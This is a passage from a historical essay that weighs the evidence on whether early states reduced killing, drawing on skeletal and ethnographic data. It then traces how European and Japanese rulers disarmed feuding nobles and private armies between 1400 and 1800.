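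Pinker also argues that evolution would not favour people who willingly sacrifice themselves for their group, since their genes would die with them. He expects that soldiers who go to near-certain death have been conscripted, paid or manipulated. This is a serious objection to some accounts of human nature, but a state can win wars with conscripts, and Pinker accepts that a group that coerces its members into fighting might expand at the expense of others.

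Whether the process is called "selection" or "history" therefore matters less than what the theory can predict. Turchin's prediction about where large states would arise was specific enough to be proved wrong, and it was fairly accurate. But Tilly's argument that war makes states leads to a similar prediction without any theory of selection, so that accuracy doesn't favour either explanation over the other.

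Researchers also disagree about how much the theory explains. Richerson et al. (2016) claimed that cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation. Tooby and Cosmides (2016) agreed that it is possible, but objected that by the end of the article the claim had weakened to saying that it should be taken seriously as one basic explanation. The evidence from states supports roughly this weaker claim.

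### Rules that people negotiate for themselves

Another explanation does not rely on competition between societies. In *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies*, Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016) argue that people can discuss their rules and choose ones that benefit them.

They start from the folk theorem, a result in game theory. If people expect to keep dealing with one another, and each can find out how the others have behaved, the threat of losing future cooperation can stop them from cheating. The theorem allows for many stable outcomes, some of them hardly better than Hobbes's war. People can negotiate to reach one of the better outcomes and then set up rules to make it last, such as appointing monitors or recording who has cheated.

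In Frank's models, policing uses up some of the enforcer's own resources. Powers and colleagues describe communities where enforcers benefit from policing, because anyone who catches a cheat keeps part of the fine. Suppose a farmer loses 1 unit of income by spending a day watching the irrigation ditches, and has a one in ten chance of catching a water thief. If he keeps half of a fine of 30 units, he collects 1.5 units on average, more than he loses. The rule can therefore survive even if he is not an altruist and his village never defeats another.

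In parts of Spain, farmers have made their own irrigation rules in assemblies for about a thousand years. Medieval merchants paid for judges who recorded complaints and imposed fines but could not force anyone to pay. A trader who refused to pay a fine would lose his reputation and, with it, future business.

These examples show convincingly that people can restrain cheating without a specialised enforcer. But the Spanish farmers and the merchants mostly lived under rulers who were already trying to limit violence, so their rules dealt more with stolen water and bad debts than with armed rivals. Powers and colleagues also recognise that agreement becomes harder as groups grow, and that some members may use their influence to write rules in their own favour. Iceland's great families had enough power to do this by the thirteenth century.

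The two explanations differ most over how societies end up with good rules when many bad ones would also be stable. Henrich points out that concern for reputation can sustain almost any custom, including a harmful one, and he thinks competition between groups helps determine which customs survive. Powers and colleagues credit negotiation instead. Both could be right, since people may negotiate a new rule that other societies later copy or are forced to adopt.

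The speed and reach of a change suggest whether negotiation or selection produced it. Negotiation better explains the Enga peace, which took less than a generation and involved clans that knew one another. But it doesn't explain well why Persia and China, thousands of miles apart, both became empires with tens of millions of subjects within a few centuries of acquiring cavalry.

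## Did killing fall when states appeared?

An empire can stop the peoples it has absorbed from fighting one another. It can also raise a larger army than any of them had, and execute or enslave its own subjects. Researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether the arrival of states made people safer. No early state left usable homicide records, so researchers rely on skeletons and on anthropologists' reports about recent societies without states.

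### What the figures measure

Some studies report the share of all deaths that were violent, and others report killings per 100,000 people a year. Converting one to the other requires the overall death rate. If 3% of a population dies each year, which was common before modern medicine, and 2% of those deaths are violent, the yearly rate is 60 killings per 100,000 people. In a modern country where 0.8% of people die each year, the same 2% would mean a rate of 16.

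To calculate a yearly killing rate, researchers need to know the population and how many years it was observed. The 22 killings Lee recorded among the !Kung come to about 29 per 100,000 people a year. In smaller groups, a single event can change the rate enormously. If a village of 100 people loses five men in a raid, its yearly rate for that decade is 500 per 100,000, while a village that escaped raids has a rate of zero. Averaging across all villages would still give the right rate, but averaging only those known for their raids would overstate it greatly.

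Archaeologists mostly count skull injuries. Walker (2001), in *A Bioarchaeological Perspective on the History of Violence*, values skeletons as direct evidence that avoids the problems of interpreting chronicles and ethnographic reports. But a healed fracture shows that the person survived the injury. According to The Past's *The ‘peaceful Neolithic’ is dead*, nearly 11% of people in western Europe during the Neolithic, the time of the first farmers, had a head injury, but only about 3% had one that would have killed them.

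Some of these injuries were accidents. *The state reduces violence, though unevenly so* cites an estimate that about 18% of people in the modern United States have had a brain injury, mostly from causes other than violence. That is close to the rate of skull injuries in many ancient cemeteries. Some killings also leave no mark on the skeleton, since a knife in the stomach may not touch bone.

### Keeley and Pinker

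The archaeologist Lawrence Keeley attacked the idea of a peaceful prehistory in *War Before Civilization* (1996). He was one of the first to notice, as Kissel explains in *War, what is it good for?*, that war killed a higher percentage of men in societies without states. Pinker built on Keeley's work in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which gives these averages:

| Population | Share of deaths due to war |
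|---|---|
| 21 prehistoric sites | 15% |
| 8 hunter-gatherer societies | 14% |
| 10 societies that farmed or mixed farming with hunting | 24.5% |
| The world in the twentieth century, including genocides and man-made famines | 3% |

Pinker also compared yearly death rates from war, which averaged 524 per 100,000 people in 27 societies without states, against 144 in twentieth-century Germany and about 60 in the twentieth-century world as a whole. He credited early states with the first great decline in violence, which he thought had cut violent deaths to roughly a fifth of their earlier rate.

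These figures don't test that claim very well. Apart from one estimate for ancient Mexico, Pinker's figures for states come from the seventeenth century or later, more than 4,000 years after the first kings. They could all be correct even if the first states had made life more dangerous.

### The choice of cases

In 2013 the anthropologist Brian Ferguson examined each of Pinker's prehistoric sites. He found that some appeared twice under different names and that others had only one violent death. He argued that the rest were unusually violent and not a fair sample of prehistory.

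Jonathan Haas and Matthew Piscitelli tried to avoid this problem by surveying all published human remains more than 10,000 years old. Scientific American's *New Study of Prehistoric Skeletons Undermines Claim That War Has Deep Evolutionary Roots* reports that they counted over 2,900 skeletons from more than 400 sites. Only four had signs of violence, excluding Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Sudan where about 24 of 59 people seem to have died violently. The estimate is sensitive to that one site, since including it would raise the share from about 0.1% to about 1%. Many remains of this age are also too fragmentary to show how the person died.

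The figures for living foragers have problems too. The Aché of Paraguay have one of the highest war death rates on Pinker's list, but the anthropologist Douglas Fry pointed out that Paraguayan frontiersmen had shot the Aché counted as war dead. Fry and Patrik Söderberg then collected reports of 148 lethal events in 21 mobile forager societies. In just over half of the events, one person killed another, and most events were accidents, executions, or the result of personal quarrels or family disputes. They concluded that foragers often commit homicide but seldom wage war. But nearly half of their cases came from one people, the Tiwi of northern Australia.

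Researchers who think war is older than farming reply that governments or stronger neighbours had already stopped many foragers from raiding before anthropologists arrived. They also point out that chimpanzees kill members of neighbouring communities. The first argument is good, but the Aché case shows that contact with states can also raise the recorded rate of killing, so nobody knows whether the record overstates or understates killing overall.

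The dispute is mostly about whether foragers had wars, but pacification also covers private killings. Foragers seem to have had fewer violent deaths of all kinds than other people without states. Max Roser's widely used table of 29 non-state societies gives an average of 488 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year. If we combine it with a similar table by Robert Kelly and keep only the nomadic foragers, the average falls to about 122. Pinker's averages are therefore high largely because they include settled and farming peoples, who came late in human history.

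### Do small societies only look violent?

Another objection is that the percentages, even if accurate, don't show that states are more peaceful. In *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017) imagine a society of 300 people with 100 fighters. A country of 10 million could not keep a third of its people under arms, because others have to feed, train and equip them. It might have an army of 50,000, or 0.5%. It would therefore expose a smaller share of its people to battle even if it were no more peaceful.

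They express this in two equations. The number of fighters is W = K × P^X, where P is the population, and the number of deaths is C = M × W^Y. If X is below 1, larger societies send a smaller share of their people to fight. If Y is above 1, larger forces lose a larger share of their fighters. Across all the societies in the data, X was 0.86 and Y was 1.18. The table applies the fitted equations to two populations.

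| Population | Fighters | Fighters as share of population | Share of fighters killed | Share of population killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 14 | 4.5% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 10 million | 105,000 | 1% | 32% | 0.3% |

The larger society sends a smaller share of its people to fight, but a larger share of those fighters die, so both societies lose about the same share of their population. This is only an illustration, because the two equations come from different sets of data. It also covers a single conflict, and the equations don't account for how often wars happen. A village that fights every few years will lose a far larger share of its people over a lifetime than a country that fights one such war in a generation.

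The results are also less clear when small societies and states are considered separately. X is then 0.96 for both, which means the number of fighters rises almost in step with population. But K is 0.08 for small societies and only 0.02 for states. Much of the difference therefore seems to be between the two types of society, so organization may matter as well as size. However, Oka and colleagues had only 18 small societies, and many of their states were at peace, which would make states look less committed to war.

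They also looked at deaths in the two world wars, where a country with ten times the population had about 6.6 times as many deaths. This fits their argument, but the margin of error includes a tenfold increase.

Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt made a similar argument from war deaths in 24 non-state societies and in the countries that fought the world wars. According to Science News' *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time*, Pinker replied that life was still far more dangerous for the average person in a society without a state. He is right that a person's safety depends on the rate of killing per person. The population argument is a good reason not to call people in small societies more warlike than people in states, but it does not change their risk of being killed. A state that forbids fifty villages to fight each other has made them into one large society, so size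 may be part of how states reduce killing.

### Foragers and early farmers

José María Gómez and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2016, covering violent deaths in about 600 human populations. They estimated that about 2% of human deaths would be violent, based on the behaviour of other mammals and our place on the evolutionary tree. The share of violent deaths in the Palaeolithic, the long period before farming, matched this estimate. It was clearly above 2% in the Iron Age and the Middle Ages, and well below it in modern times.

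Gómez and colleagues also sorted the populations by type of society. Bands and tribes were not clearly different from the 2% estimate, chiefdoms were above it, and states were below it. The result for states is hard to reconcile with the Iron Age and the Middle Ages, when there were many states and violent death was most common. The low average for states may come mostly from modern countries with good statistics.

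Most studies of small societies concern farmers, as *Violence Before Agriculture* points out, although 96% of human history happened before farming. Halstead and Thomson reworked Gómez's data in 2022 to separate farmers from people who did not farm. Among nearly 13,000 skeletons of non-farmers from the first millennia after the ice age, 1.7% had signs of violent death. Among nearly 12,000 skeletons of farmers from the same period, 5.2% did. After adjusting for wounds that leave no trace on bone, Halstead and Thomson estimated yearly rates of violent death of about 103 per 100,000 people before farming and 277 among early farmers.

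These averages combine very different places, and farmers' cemeteries may be easier to find after a massacre. But like the ethnographic tables, they show more killing among farmers without states than among foragers. If that is right, the first states arose among people who were already unusually violent, and a fall from that level would not necessarily have made anyone safer than their foraging ancestors.

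### Twelve thousand years in the Middle East

Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023), in *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, tracked violence through the rise of the first states. They collected records of 3,539 people aged 15 or over from Turkey, Iran, Iraq, Syria, Lebanon, Israel and Jordan. They counted weapon wounds and injuries to the skull above the line of a hat brim, where blows are more likely than falls to cause damage. About 9% had such an injury. The count includes healed injuries, so it measures violence rather than deaths.

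The last column of the table compares each period with the Chalcolithic, or Copper Age, when the first cities and small early states appeared. The comparisons are rough conversions of the study's regression results, which adjust for region, settlement type (town or village), battle sites and royal burials.

| Period | Skeletons | Violence compared with the Chalcolithic |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4500 BCE | 1,186 | 0.26 |
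| Chalcolithic, 4500–3300 BCE | 581 | 1 |
| Early Bronze Age, 3300–2000 BCE | 1,175 | 0.45 |
| Middle Bronze Age, 2000–1550 BCE | 199 | 0.16 |
| Late Bronze Age, 1550–1200 BCE | 65 | 2.0 (could be chance) |
| Iron Age, 1200–400 BCE | 333 | 0.33 |

Violence thus peaked while the first states were forming, and it fell only under their successors. Baten and colleagues suggest that people were crowding into towns and competing for resources while rulers were still too weak to settle their disputes. Territorial kingdoms appeared in Mesopotamia around 2500 BCE, and written laws and courts spread most between 2400 and 1700 BCE, as injuries were declining. Droughts and new weapons did not explain the decline in their tests, but Baten and colleagues do not claim to have proved that states caused it.

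The evidence for this story is uneven. Only 12 of the Chalcolithic skeletons come from Mesopotamia, where the first cities arose. Two thirds of all the skeletons come from Turkey, where injuries did not fall significantly between the Chalcolithic and the Early Bronze Age. Much of the overall fall came from the Levant, the lands along the eastern Mediterranean, where injuries fell by a large amount.

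The evidence for the later rise, after 1550 BCE, is weaker still. Iran had the highest injury rate of any region, and it supplied 209 of the 333 Iron Age skeletons but only two from the whole Bronze Age. Once the regression adjusts for region, violence in the Iron Age is no higher than in the Early Bronze Age. Of the three Bronze Age periods, only the Middle Bronze Age had less violence than the Iron Age, and it has just 199 skeletons. A rise would still make sense, since drought and invasion destroyed many cities and the Assyrians then built an empire by conquest and deportation.

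The study also sets aside some of the violence that states committed. It adjusts for royal burials because some rulers had servants killed to accompany them. This makes sense for measuring how often subjects attacked one another, but the state killed those servants. Bronze Age kings also sent armies abroad and relied increasingly on professional soldiers. A man who died on a distant campaign would rarely be buried in his home town, so a cemetery there could look more peaceful partly because men were being killed elsewhere.

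### Empires in the Andes

South America offers a separate test, because its states arose without contact with the Middle East. In 2022, the archaeologist Elizabeth Arkush compiled evidence of injuries from across the Andes. According to the summary of her results in *Broken Skulls and the State!*, violence rose after 400 BCE, as people built forts on hilltops, and between 1000 and 1450 CE more than 30% of skeletons in some highland regions had signs of injury. Violence seems to have fallen after the Inca conquered the region in the fifteenth century and stopped communities from fighting each other.

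In the Nazca highlands of Peru, violence rose after the Wari empire collapsed. *Leveraging Multi‐Isotope Systems to Investigate Conflict, Food Insecurity, and Elevated Nitrogen Isotope Values* (2026) compares 97 skulls from the Wari period with 267 from the centuries after it. The average number of injuries per person rose from 0.10 to 0.80. In the later period, 13% of people had wounds from around the time of death, and women, children and old people often had blows to the back of the head, as if they had been running away.

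These cases suggest that strong states kept the peace and that people suffered when those states fell. But McCool, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years*, found almost no such pattern across the Andes as a whole. They used Arkush's records of nearly 8,000 people to test which conditions best predicted that a person would have no violent injury. On the coast, the predicted chance of having no such injury ranged from 0.70 to about 0.83 depending on how crowded the region was, but stayed at 0.82 whatever the level of political organization. Inland, it fell only from 0.72 to 0.71 as political organization increased.

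McCool and colleagues call this result tentative because they had only a crude ranking of political complexity, which doesn't distinguish a well-run empire from one in the middle of a civil war. The Inca also ruled for only about a century of the 10,000-year record. The model was only moderately accurate. Given one injured person and one uninjured person, it would identify the injured one about two times in three. The study is still a reason not to read too much into a few famous empires, since their rise and fall often coincided with changes in climate and population.

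### A single curve or several?

Fry describes the history of violence as an n-shaped curve, low among early foragers, high after people settled down, and low again in modern times. This fits the evidence better than a steady decline from a violent prehistory. Pinker was probably right that people in modern states are much safer than people in most of the stateless societies of recent times, but there is little evidence that early foragers were as violent as his averages suggest.

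Even the n-shaped curve is too simple, because violence did not rise at the same stage everywhere. In the Middle East, violence peaked in the Chalcolithic, thousands of years after people began farming. In a 2026 review of skeletal evidence, Manuel Eisner and his co-author Peng found that some regions had their lowest injury rates in settled villages before states appeared. *The state reduces violence, though unevenly so* gives the southern Andes as one such region. Eisner and Peng found some of the highest rates during civil wars and after empires collapsed, and warn that the "mere presence" of states "does not guarantee pacification".

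Their review is also evidence against Pinker's highest figures. In ordinary cemeteries, about 1% to 3% of people had skull injuries from around the time of death, far below the 15% average for his prehistoric sites. Some killings leave the skull intact, so the true share of violent deaths must be higher, but probably not five times higher.

Killing therefore most likely rose and fell repeatedly. It often increased as people crowded into towns and chiefdoms. It fell under some states that could enforce their laws, and rose again when those states broke down. The very low rates of modern Europe came much later, mostly after 1300, and the first states contributed little to them.

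### Killing by the state

Viking Age Scandinavia allows a more direct comparison, because Norway and Denmark had similar cultures but different governments. Danish kings were strong enough to build large fortresses, while power in Norway was divided among many local leaders. In 2024, Jan Bill and colleagues compared skeletons from the two countries and found that 11 of 30 Norwegians (37%) had died violently, compared with about 7% of 82 Danes. Archaeologists have also found some 3,000 swords from the period in Norway but only a few dozen in Denmark.

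The gap is too large to be due to chance, even with so few skeletons. The true share could plausibly be 20% to 56% in Norway and 3% to 15% in Denmark. A bigger worry is that the 30 people whose skeletons survived Norway's acid soil, which destroys most bones, may not have been typical.

Most of the Danes who died violently had been executed, many by beheading, so private killing must have been even rarer in Denmark than the 7% suggests. The graves show pacification within Denmark, but not the violence Danes committed abroad. Danish fleets raided and conquered parts of England in the same centuries, and the people they killed there were buried in England.

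States do not seem to have been gentler than other societies towards wartime enemies. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (2025) found that, in a worldwide sample, more complex societies were not clearly more or less likely to kill enemies indiscriminately.

Deaths from slavery are even harder to count. A slave who died of hunger or overwork has no wound for an archaeologist to record, and tables of war deaths leave out captives who survived a raid but died years later in a mine or a field. Mesopotamian kings and Viking chieftains both took captives for labour. Subjects of an early state may have been safer from their neighbours but in more danger from their ruler, and no one has yet been able to estimate the combined risk for any of the first states.

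## How rulers disarmed nobles and private armies, 1400 to 1800

Danish kings of the Viking Age could have a killer beheaded, but five hundred years later many rulers still could not safely arrest a great lord. Such lords had castles, cannon and hundreds of armed followers, and rulers needed those followers for their own wars. Tilly thought kings had to destroy, buy off or absorb these men, and most kings did some of each.

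Lords in the German lands considered their feuds lawful. In *Land and Lordship* (1939), the Austrian historian Otto Brunner argued that feud was part of the law there. A noble who believed someone had violated his rights could declare a feud, provided he gave a few days' notice. He then burned his enemy's villages and drove off the cattle until the enemy agreed to settle. A ruler who banned feuding was taking away a right. Gadi Algazi objected in 1996 that Brunner had made too much of the protection lords gave their peasants, who needed it mainly because other lords kept attacking them. The two views are compatible, since lords could feud lawfully and still profit from the danger their feuds created for peasants.

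### The Holy Roman Empire: a ban without an army

In August 1495, King Maximilian I and the Imperial Diet, the assembly of the Holy Roman Empire's princes, nobles and cities, agreed at Worms to the Empire's first permanent ban on feuds. The princes and cities wanted safer territories and, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *No more robber barons*, had pressed Maximilian to act. Baumbach's *Ewiger Landfrieden 1495* notes that the Empire had announced similar restrictions several times since 1467.

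*Imperial Reform (1495)*, from German History in Documents and Images, reproduces a law that forbade people of every rank to make war on one another, declare a feud, or feed and shelter anyone who did. They had to take their quarrels to court, and a new Imperial Chamber Court would hear them. Anyone who broke the peace fell under the imperial ban, which let others seize him and his property without liability. His alliances became void, and his fiefs (lands held from an overlord) went back to the overlord.

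Like outlawry in Iceland, the ban worked only if somebody was willing to go after the banned man. If he had a fortress, his victims had to ask the king and the Diet for help, or the chief judge could call a special meeting. The Diet also approved a tax, the Common Penny, to pay for keeping order and fighting the Turks. A person worth 1,000 florins would pay 1 florin, or 0.1%, a year for four years. Even this was too much to collect, and the Empire abandoned the tax after 1544.

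The imperial ban did little to deter the knight Götz von Berlichingen. Maximilian imposed it on him in 1512 for robbing a party of merchants under Nuremberg's protection. Two years later Götz paid 14,000 gulden to have the ban lifted, which in Hobbes's terms was a price rather than a punishment. By 1516 he was feuding again, and he took more than 8,000 ducats in ransom for a captured count.

Princes and cities did more than the court to stop feuding knights. In 1523 the Swabian League, an alliance of southern princes and cities, sent an army through Franconia and destroyed 23 castles belonging to knights accused of feuding or of helping feuders. The same year, three princes besieged Franz von Sickingen, the most powerful knight in the Empire, and he died of his wounds. From 1555, regional groups of territories called imperial circles had a duty to enforce the peace. The last great knightly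 feud ended in 1567, when the Elector of Saxony's troops captured Wilhelm von Grumbach, and the victors executed him. Grumbach's men had killed the bishop of Würzburg.

Some knights gained from the growth of princely government. Hillay Zmora, who studied Franconian feuds from 1440 to 1567, found that many feuders were rich men who governed districts for the princes or lent them money. Princes competed for their service, and they used their positions to fight over local land and authority. In Zmora's account, state-building therefore encouraged feuding at first. Feuding declined as the princes grew stronger and the knights organised to defend themselves. The knights of Franconia, Swabia and the Rhineland won recognition as direct subjects of the emperor, so they paid him subsidies instead of paying taxes to the princes.

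No single ruler in the Holy Roman Empire was strong enough to disarm everyone else. Together, the princes and cities were stronger than the knights and disarmed them, but the princes kept their own armies. They fought one another in 1546 and again in the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, which killed several million people.

### England: fines, bonds and the court

English lords gave men fees and livery (a uniform or badge), and in return the men fought for them, ran their estates or supported them in lawsuits. McKelvie writes in *The Legality of Bastard Feudalism* (2012) that governments also obtained the service they needed this way. Kings therefore restricted the practice without trying to end it. A chronology from the Ames Foundation lists a statute of 1377 against maintenance (the improper backing of other people's lawsuits) and an ordinance of 1390 on livery and maintenance. Later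 statutes made exceptions for soldiers in the king's war (1429), for liveries the king had ordered (1461) and for lawful service (1468).

Henry VII won the crown in battle in 1485, after thirty years of intermittent civil war. According to his Star Chamber Act of 1487, printed in *Henry VII*, a selection of his statutes, retainers, bribed jurors and dishonest sheriffs had left the laws with little effect. The act gave a small panel of ministers, lords and judges the power to summon and question offenders. The panel did not need a jury, which a lord's men could have frightened in his own county.

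In another statute in 1504, the king admitted that earlier laws on livery had had little effect. Anyone who gave or accepted an unlawful badge now had to pay 100 shillings (£5), and an informer could receive part of the money. Lords could still employ household servants, officials and lawyers.

In 1507 a court found that Lord Bergavenny had kept 471 men unlawfully for 30 months. The penalty was £5 per man per month, so he owed £70,650, far more than he could pay. Henry VII settled for £5,000 in instalments and ordered him to stay out of Kent and the neighbouring counties without permission to enter. The king could still demand the rest of the debt, which gave Bergavenny a strong reason to behave. J. R. Lander found that 46 or 47 of the 62 noble families of the reign were at the king's mercy at some point because of similar debts, bonds or convictions.

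Henry could do this partly because confiscated estates had made him much richer than any of his subjects. But he had no standing army beyond a small guard, and he and his son still relied on their nobles' followers to fight their wars. Lawrence Stone argued in *The Crisis of the Aristocracy* (1965) that the Tudors wore down private armies over more than a century. Nobles spent more time at court seeking offices, pensions and grants of land, and their tenants became less willing to fight for them.

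The Earl of Essex depended on such favours. Much of his income came from duties on sweet wines, which Elizabeth I let him collect until she refused to renew the grant in 1600. A few months later he led about 300 men through London to try to seize the court. Almost nobody joined them, and Elizabeth had him beheaded.

Lawsuits gave nobles another way to pursue an enemy. But Brown's *Gentlemen & Thugs in 17th-Century Britain* questions how far courtly manners had stopped aristocrats from using violence and taking the law into their own hands. English nobles also led armies on both sides of the civil war in 1642, although by then they were fighting for king or parliament and not to settle private quarrels.

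### France: from private castles to royal regiments

Cardinal Richelieu later recalled that when he became Louis XIII's chief minister in 1624, the Huguenots (French Protestants) shared the state with the king, and the most powerful provincial governors behaved "as if they were sovereign in their offices" (*Richelieu Evaluates the State of the French Monarchy*). He had reason to exaggerate the disorder, since he took credit for ending it. But the Huguenots did have fortified towns and garrisons, and great nobles had revolted several times since 1614.

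In 1626 the French king ordered the demolition of every stronghold that he didn't need for defence. Strongholds on the frontiers would stay. In the extract in the Hanover Historical Texts Project's *Edict of 1626 ordering the demolition of the feudal castles in France* (1995), he justifies the order by saying that garrisons in the interior cost money and served no purpose, that troublemakers used the castles as refuges, and that assemblies of his subjects had asked for the demolitions more than once. In 1628 the king's army starved the Huguenot port of La Rochelle into surrender, and a year later the Huguenots lost their remaining fortified towns but kept the right to worship.

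Demolishing castles did not stop nobles from raising armies. In 1648, when Louis XIV was nine, the judges of Paris led a revolt known as the Fronde, and several princes soon revolted too. The Prince of Condé, one of France's best generals, fought the royal army with troops loyal to him and then took a command under the king of Spain. The crown had more money and cannon than any noble, but the king was too young to command an army or decide whom to reward.

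Louis pardoned Condé in 1659 and later put him in charge of royal armies, and he treated other nobles similarly. He and his ministers took control of officers' promotions and expanded the army to more than 300,000 men in the 1690s. Nobles could still lead regiments, which they often had to buy, but they led them for the king. From 1682 the greatest families also competed for pensions and posts at Versailles. William Beik's 1985 study of Languedoc, a southern province, found that Louis won over its elites partly by giving them a share of the taxes they helped him collect. Powerful men therefore had privileges to lose if they fought, as in North, Wallis and Weingast's natural state.

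Stuart Carroll's *Blood and Violence in Early Modern France* (2006) argues that many duels were small battles in which the fighters ignored the rules, and that duelling continued the blood feud instead of replacing it. Carroll disputes the idea that French nobles gradually learned to restrain themselves. He treats the huge standing army as one response to their violence, and says it made French society more military. His *Enmity and Violence in Early Modern Europe* (2023) compares France with Italy, Germany and England, and describes how people also used the law to pursue their enemies. More courts did not necessarily reduce hatred, though lawsuits are usually less deadly than duels.

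### Japan: lords who kept their armies

Toyotomi Hideyoshi came to rule Japan after a century of war between regional lords. In his *Letter to the Viceroy of the Indies* (1591), he wrote that the country had long had more days of disorder than of peace. He had ordered the lords to stop fighting and let him settle their boundaries. When a vassal of the powerful Hōjō family seized a castle that Hideyoshi had awarded to a rival, Hideyoshi besieged the Hōjō capital in 1590 with perhaps 200,000 men and took all the family's lands.

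In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered officials to collect swords, bows, spears and guns from the people of the provinces. According to the edict, weapons made taxes hard to collect and encouraged uprisings. He promised to melt the swords down into nails and bolts for a giant Buddha, so that their owners would benefit in the next life as well as this one. A later order told villages to expel former soldiers who had taken up farming, and made the whole village liable if it hid one. These rules kept farmers from rising through military service, as Hideyoshi himself had done.

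Officials in one Japanese county of about 3,400 households collected 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 700 daggers and 160 spears, or about one weapon per household, according to SamuraiWiki's *Sword Hunt*. *Sword Hunt* concludes that the samurai, about 5% of the population, gained a monopoly on violence. In a popular version of the story, the Japanese then gave up guns for more than two centuries.

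Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun* (2018) draws on Hisashi Fujiki and other Japanese historians to show that villagers kept many of their weapons. In 1687 the peasants of the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its samurai had only 200. The peasants used theirs against animals that damaged crops. After a large uprising in 1637–38, a lord confiscated 324 guns and about 1,450 swords from the surviving rebels, and his successor returned them the next year.

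The government mainly regulated who could carry swords in public and how people used their weapons. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that fought over land or water with bows, spears or guns. Surviving records describe villages that had hundreds of weapons but didn't use them because they feared this punishment. Villages could also take their disputes to court. They controlled guns themselves, and one refused to let a man keep using his because it judged him selfish. Enomoto therefore describes a society with many weapons and little private violence, though the records can't show how much of the restraint came from fear and how much from trust in the courts.

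Japan's rulers defeated rival lords in war, then limited how many castles each remaining lord could keep. Tokugawa Ieyasu won the Battle of Sekigahara in 1600, two years after Hideyoshi's death, and his family ended up with about 30% of the country's land, according to the World History Encyclopedia. In 1615 he destroyed Hideyoshi's heirs at Osaka. His government then allowed each lord one castle, which reduced the number in Japan from about 3,000 to about 170, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *From Warfare to Governance*.

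Other rules of 1615, listed in SamuraiWiki's *Buke Shohatto*, required lords to report castle repairs and forbade them to arrange marriages with one another privately. A 1635 revision banned alliances and set out the system of alternate residence, which required most lords to spend every other year in Edo, now Tokyo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Travel and a second household used up much of the money lords could have spent on soldiers.

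In return, the lords kept their domains, their taxes and their own armies. According to SamuraiWiki, the government could not force the most powerful "outside" lords to follow its rules inside their domains. It relied on their sense of honour and on keeping them from allying against it. The arrangement lasted about 250 years, which is strong evidence that a ruler can keep the peace without completely disarming his rivals. It ended when two outside domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, allied and overthrew the Tokugawa in 1868.

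### Scotland: paid arbitration, then occupation

Scottish kings began from a weaker position. In 1567 a group of nobles forced Mary, Queen of Scots to abdicate and crowned her infant son, James VI. Brown's *The Nobility of Jacobean Scotland, 1567-1625* calls this the low point of the monarchy's decline. As an adult, James faced critics who wanted him to enforce the peace. According to the local-history site Glen Discovery, he also had to avoid alarming the many people who believed private rights limited what the state could do.

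James VI of Scotland's act of 1598 built on the old custom of settlement between kin groups. The king's council could summon the two sides of a feud and make them accept arbitration by friends of both. If only one side had lost a man, his relatives could still prosecute the killer but had to drop their quarrel with the killer's family. This protected many people whom they might otherwise have killed in revenge. The act also let nobles keep much of their standing as heads of their kin.

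After James inherited the English throne in 1603, Scottish nobles could seek favours at a much richer court. Feuding had largely died out in the Lowlands by about the 1620s. But in the Highlands, clan chiefs kept their own law courts and could call out their tenants to fight. Many chiefs later supported the Jacobites, who wanted to restore the exiled Stuart kings.

After a Jacobite rising in 1715, Parliament banned weapons in much of the Highlands and paid people who handed them in. General George Wade reported in 1724 that clans loyal to the government had mostly complied. The Jacobite clans had turned in rusty weapons and kept the good ones, so the law had mainly disarmed the government's supporters. Wade led a second attempt under an act of 1725 and built roads so that soldiers could reach the glens. In 1745 Charles Edward Stuart still raised several thousand Highlanders and marched them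 as far south as Derby.

The British army defeated the Jacobite rebels at Culloden in April 1746, killed many of the wounded and burned houses across the western Highlands. Soldiers were now stationed throughout the region, and Parliament again banned weapons there, along with Highland dress. An act of 1747 abolished the private courts of Scottish landowners, who received about £152,000 in compensation. The army also offered Highland gentlemen commissions. Simon Fraser, whose father had been executed for his part in the rising, raised a regiment for Britain in 1757 and eventually got the family estates back.

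The chiefs' tenants received no such payment. Once a chief no longer needed fighting men, he had less reason to keep many families on his land, and in the following decades landlords evicted thousands of them to make room for sheep.

### How long it took

| Country | First measure | Last major rising or feud | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holy Roman Empire | 1495, feuds banned | 1567, Grumbach's defeat | 72 |
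| England | 1390, livery restricted | 1601, Essex's revolt | 211 |
| France | 1626, castles demolished | 1653, end of the Fronde | 27 |
| Japan | 1588, sword hunt | 1615, fall of Osaka | 27 |
| Scotland | 1598, act on feuding | 1746, Culloden | 148 |

These dates are partly a matter of choice. French kings had tried to ban private war since the thirteenth century, so counting from 1626 makes their success look much too quick. The table also leaves out wars between princes in the Empire and the English civil war. But the two shortest periods followed long civil wars that had left one ruler with a stronger army than any single rival. A ruler without that advantage could wait generations after passing a law for nobles to obey it.

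### Poland: nobles who stayed armed

Polish nobles made up perhaps 6% to 8% of the population, a far larger share than in France or England. From 1573 they elected their kings, and each new king had to accept that the nobles could refuse to obey him if he broke his promises. By custom, they could also lawfully form a confederation, a league of armed nobles with a political aim. Great landowners kept private armies of hundreds or even thousands of men.

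The Polish king could not outspend the great nobles or easily buy them off. They were rich from selling grain that serfs grew on their estates, and they controlled the parliament, which decided how much tax he could raise for soldiers. Nobles held many offices for life, so he could not take an office back from one who turned against him. From 1652, a single deputy could also block all of a parliament's decisions. In 1665, Jerzy Lubomirski led a revolt against a plan to choose the next king while the current one was still alive, and he defeated the royal army the following year.

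Poland's nobles had good reasons to distrust a strong king, since they had seen what happened to nobles elsewhere. They had also agreed in 1573 to keep the peace between religions, and Poland largely escaped the religious civil wars of France and Germany. But in 1717 the parliament fixed the army at 24,000 men, and the actual number was smaller. By 1740 Prussia, with far fewer people, had an army of about 80,000.

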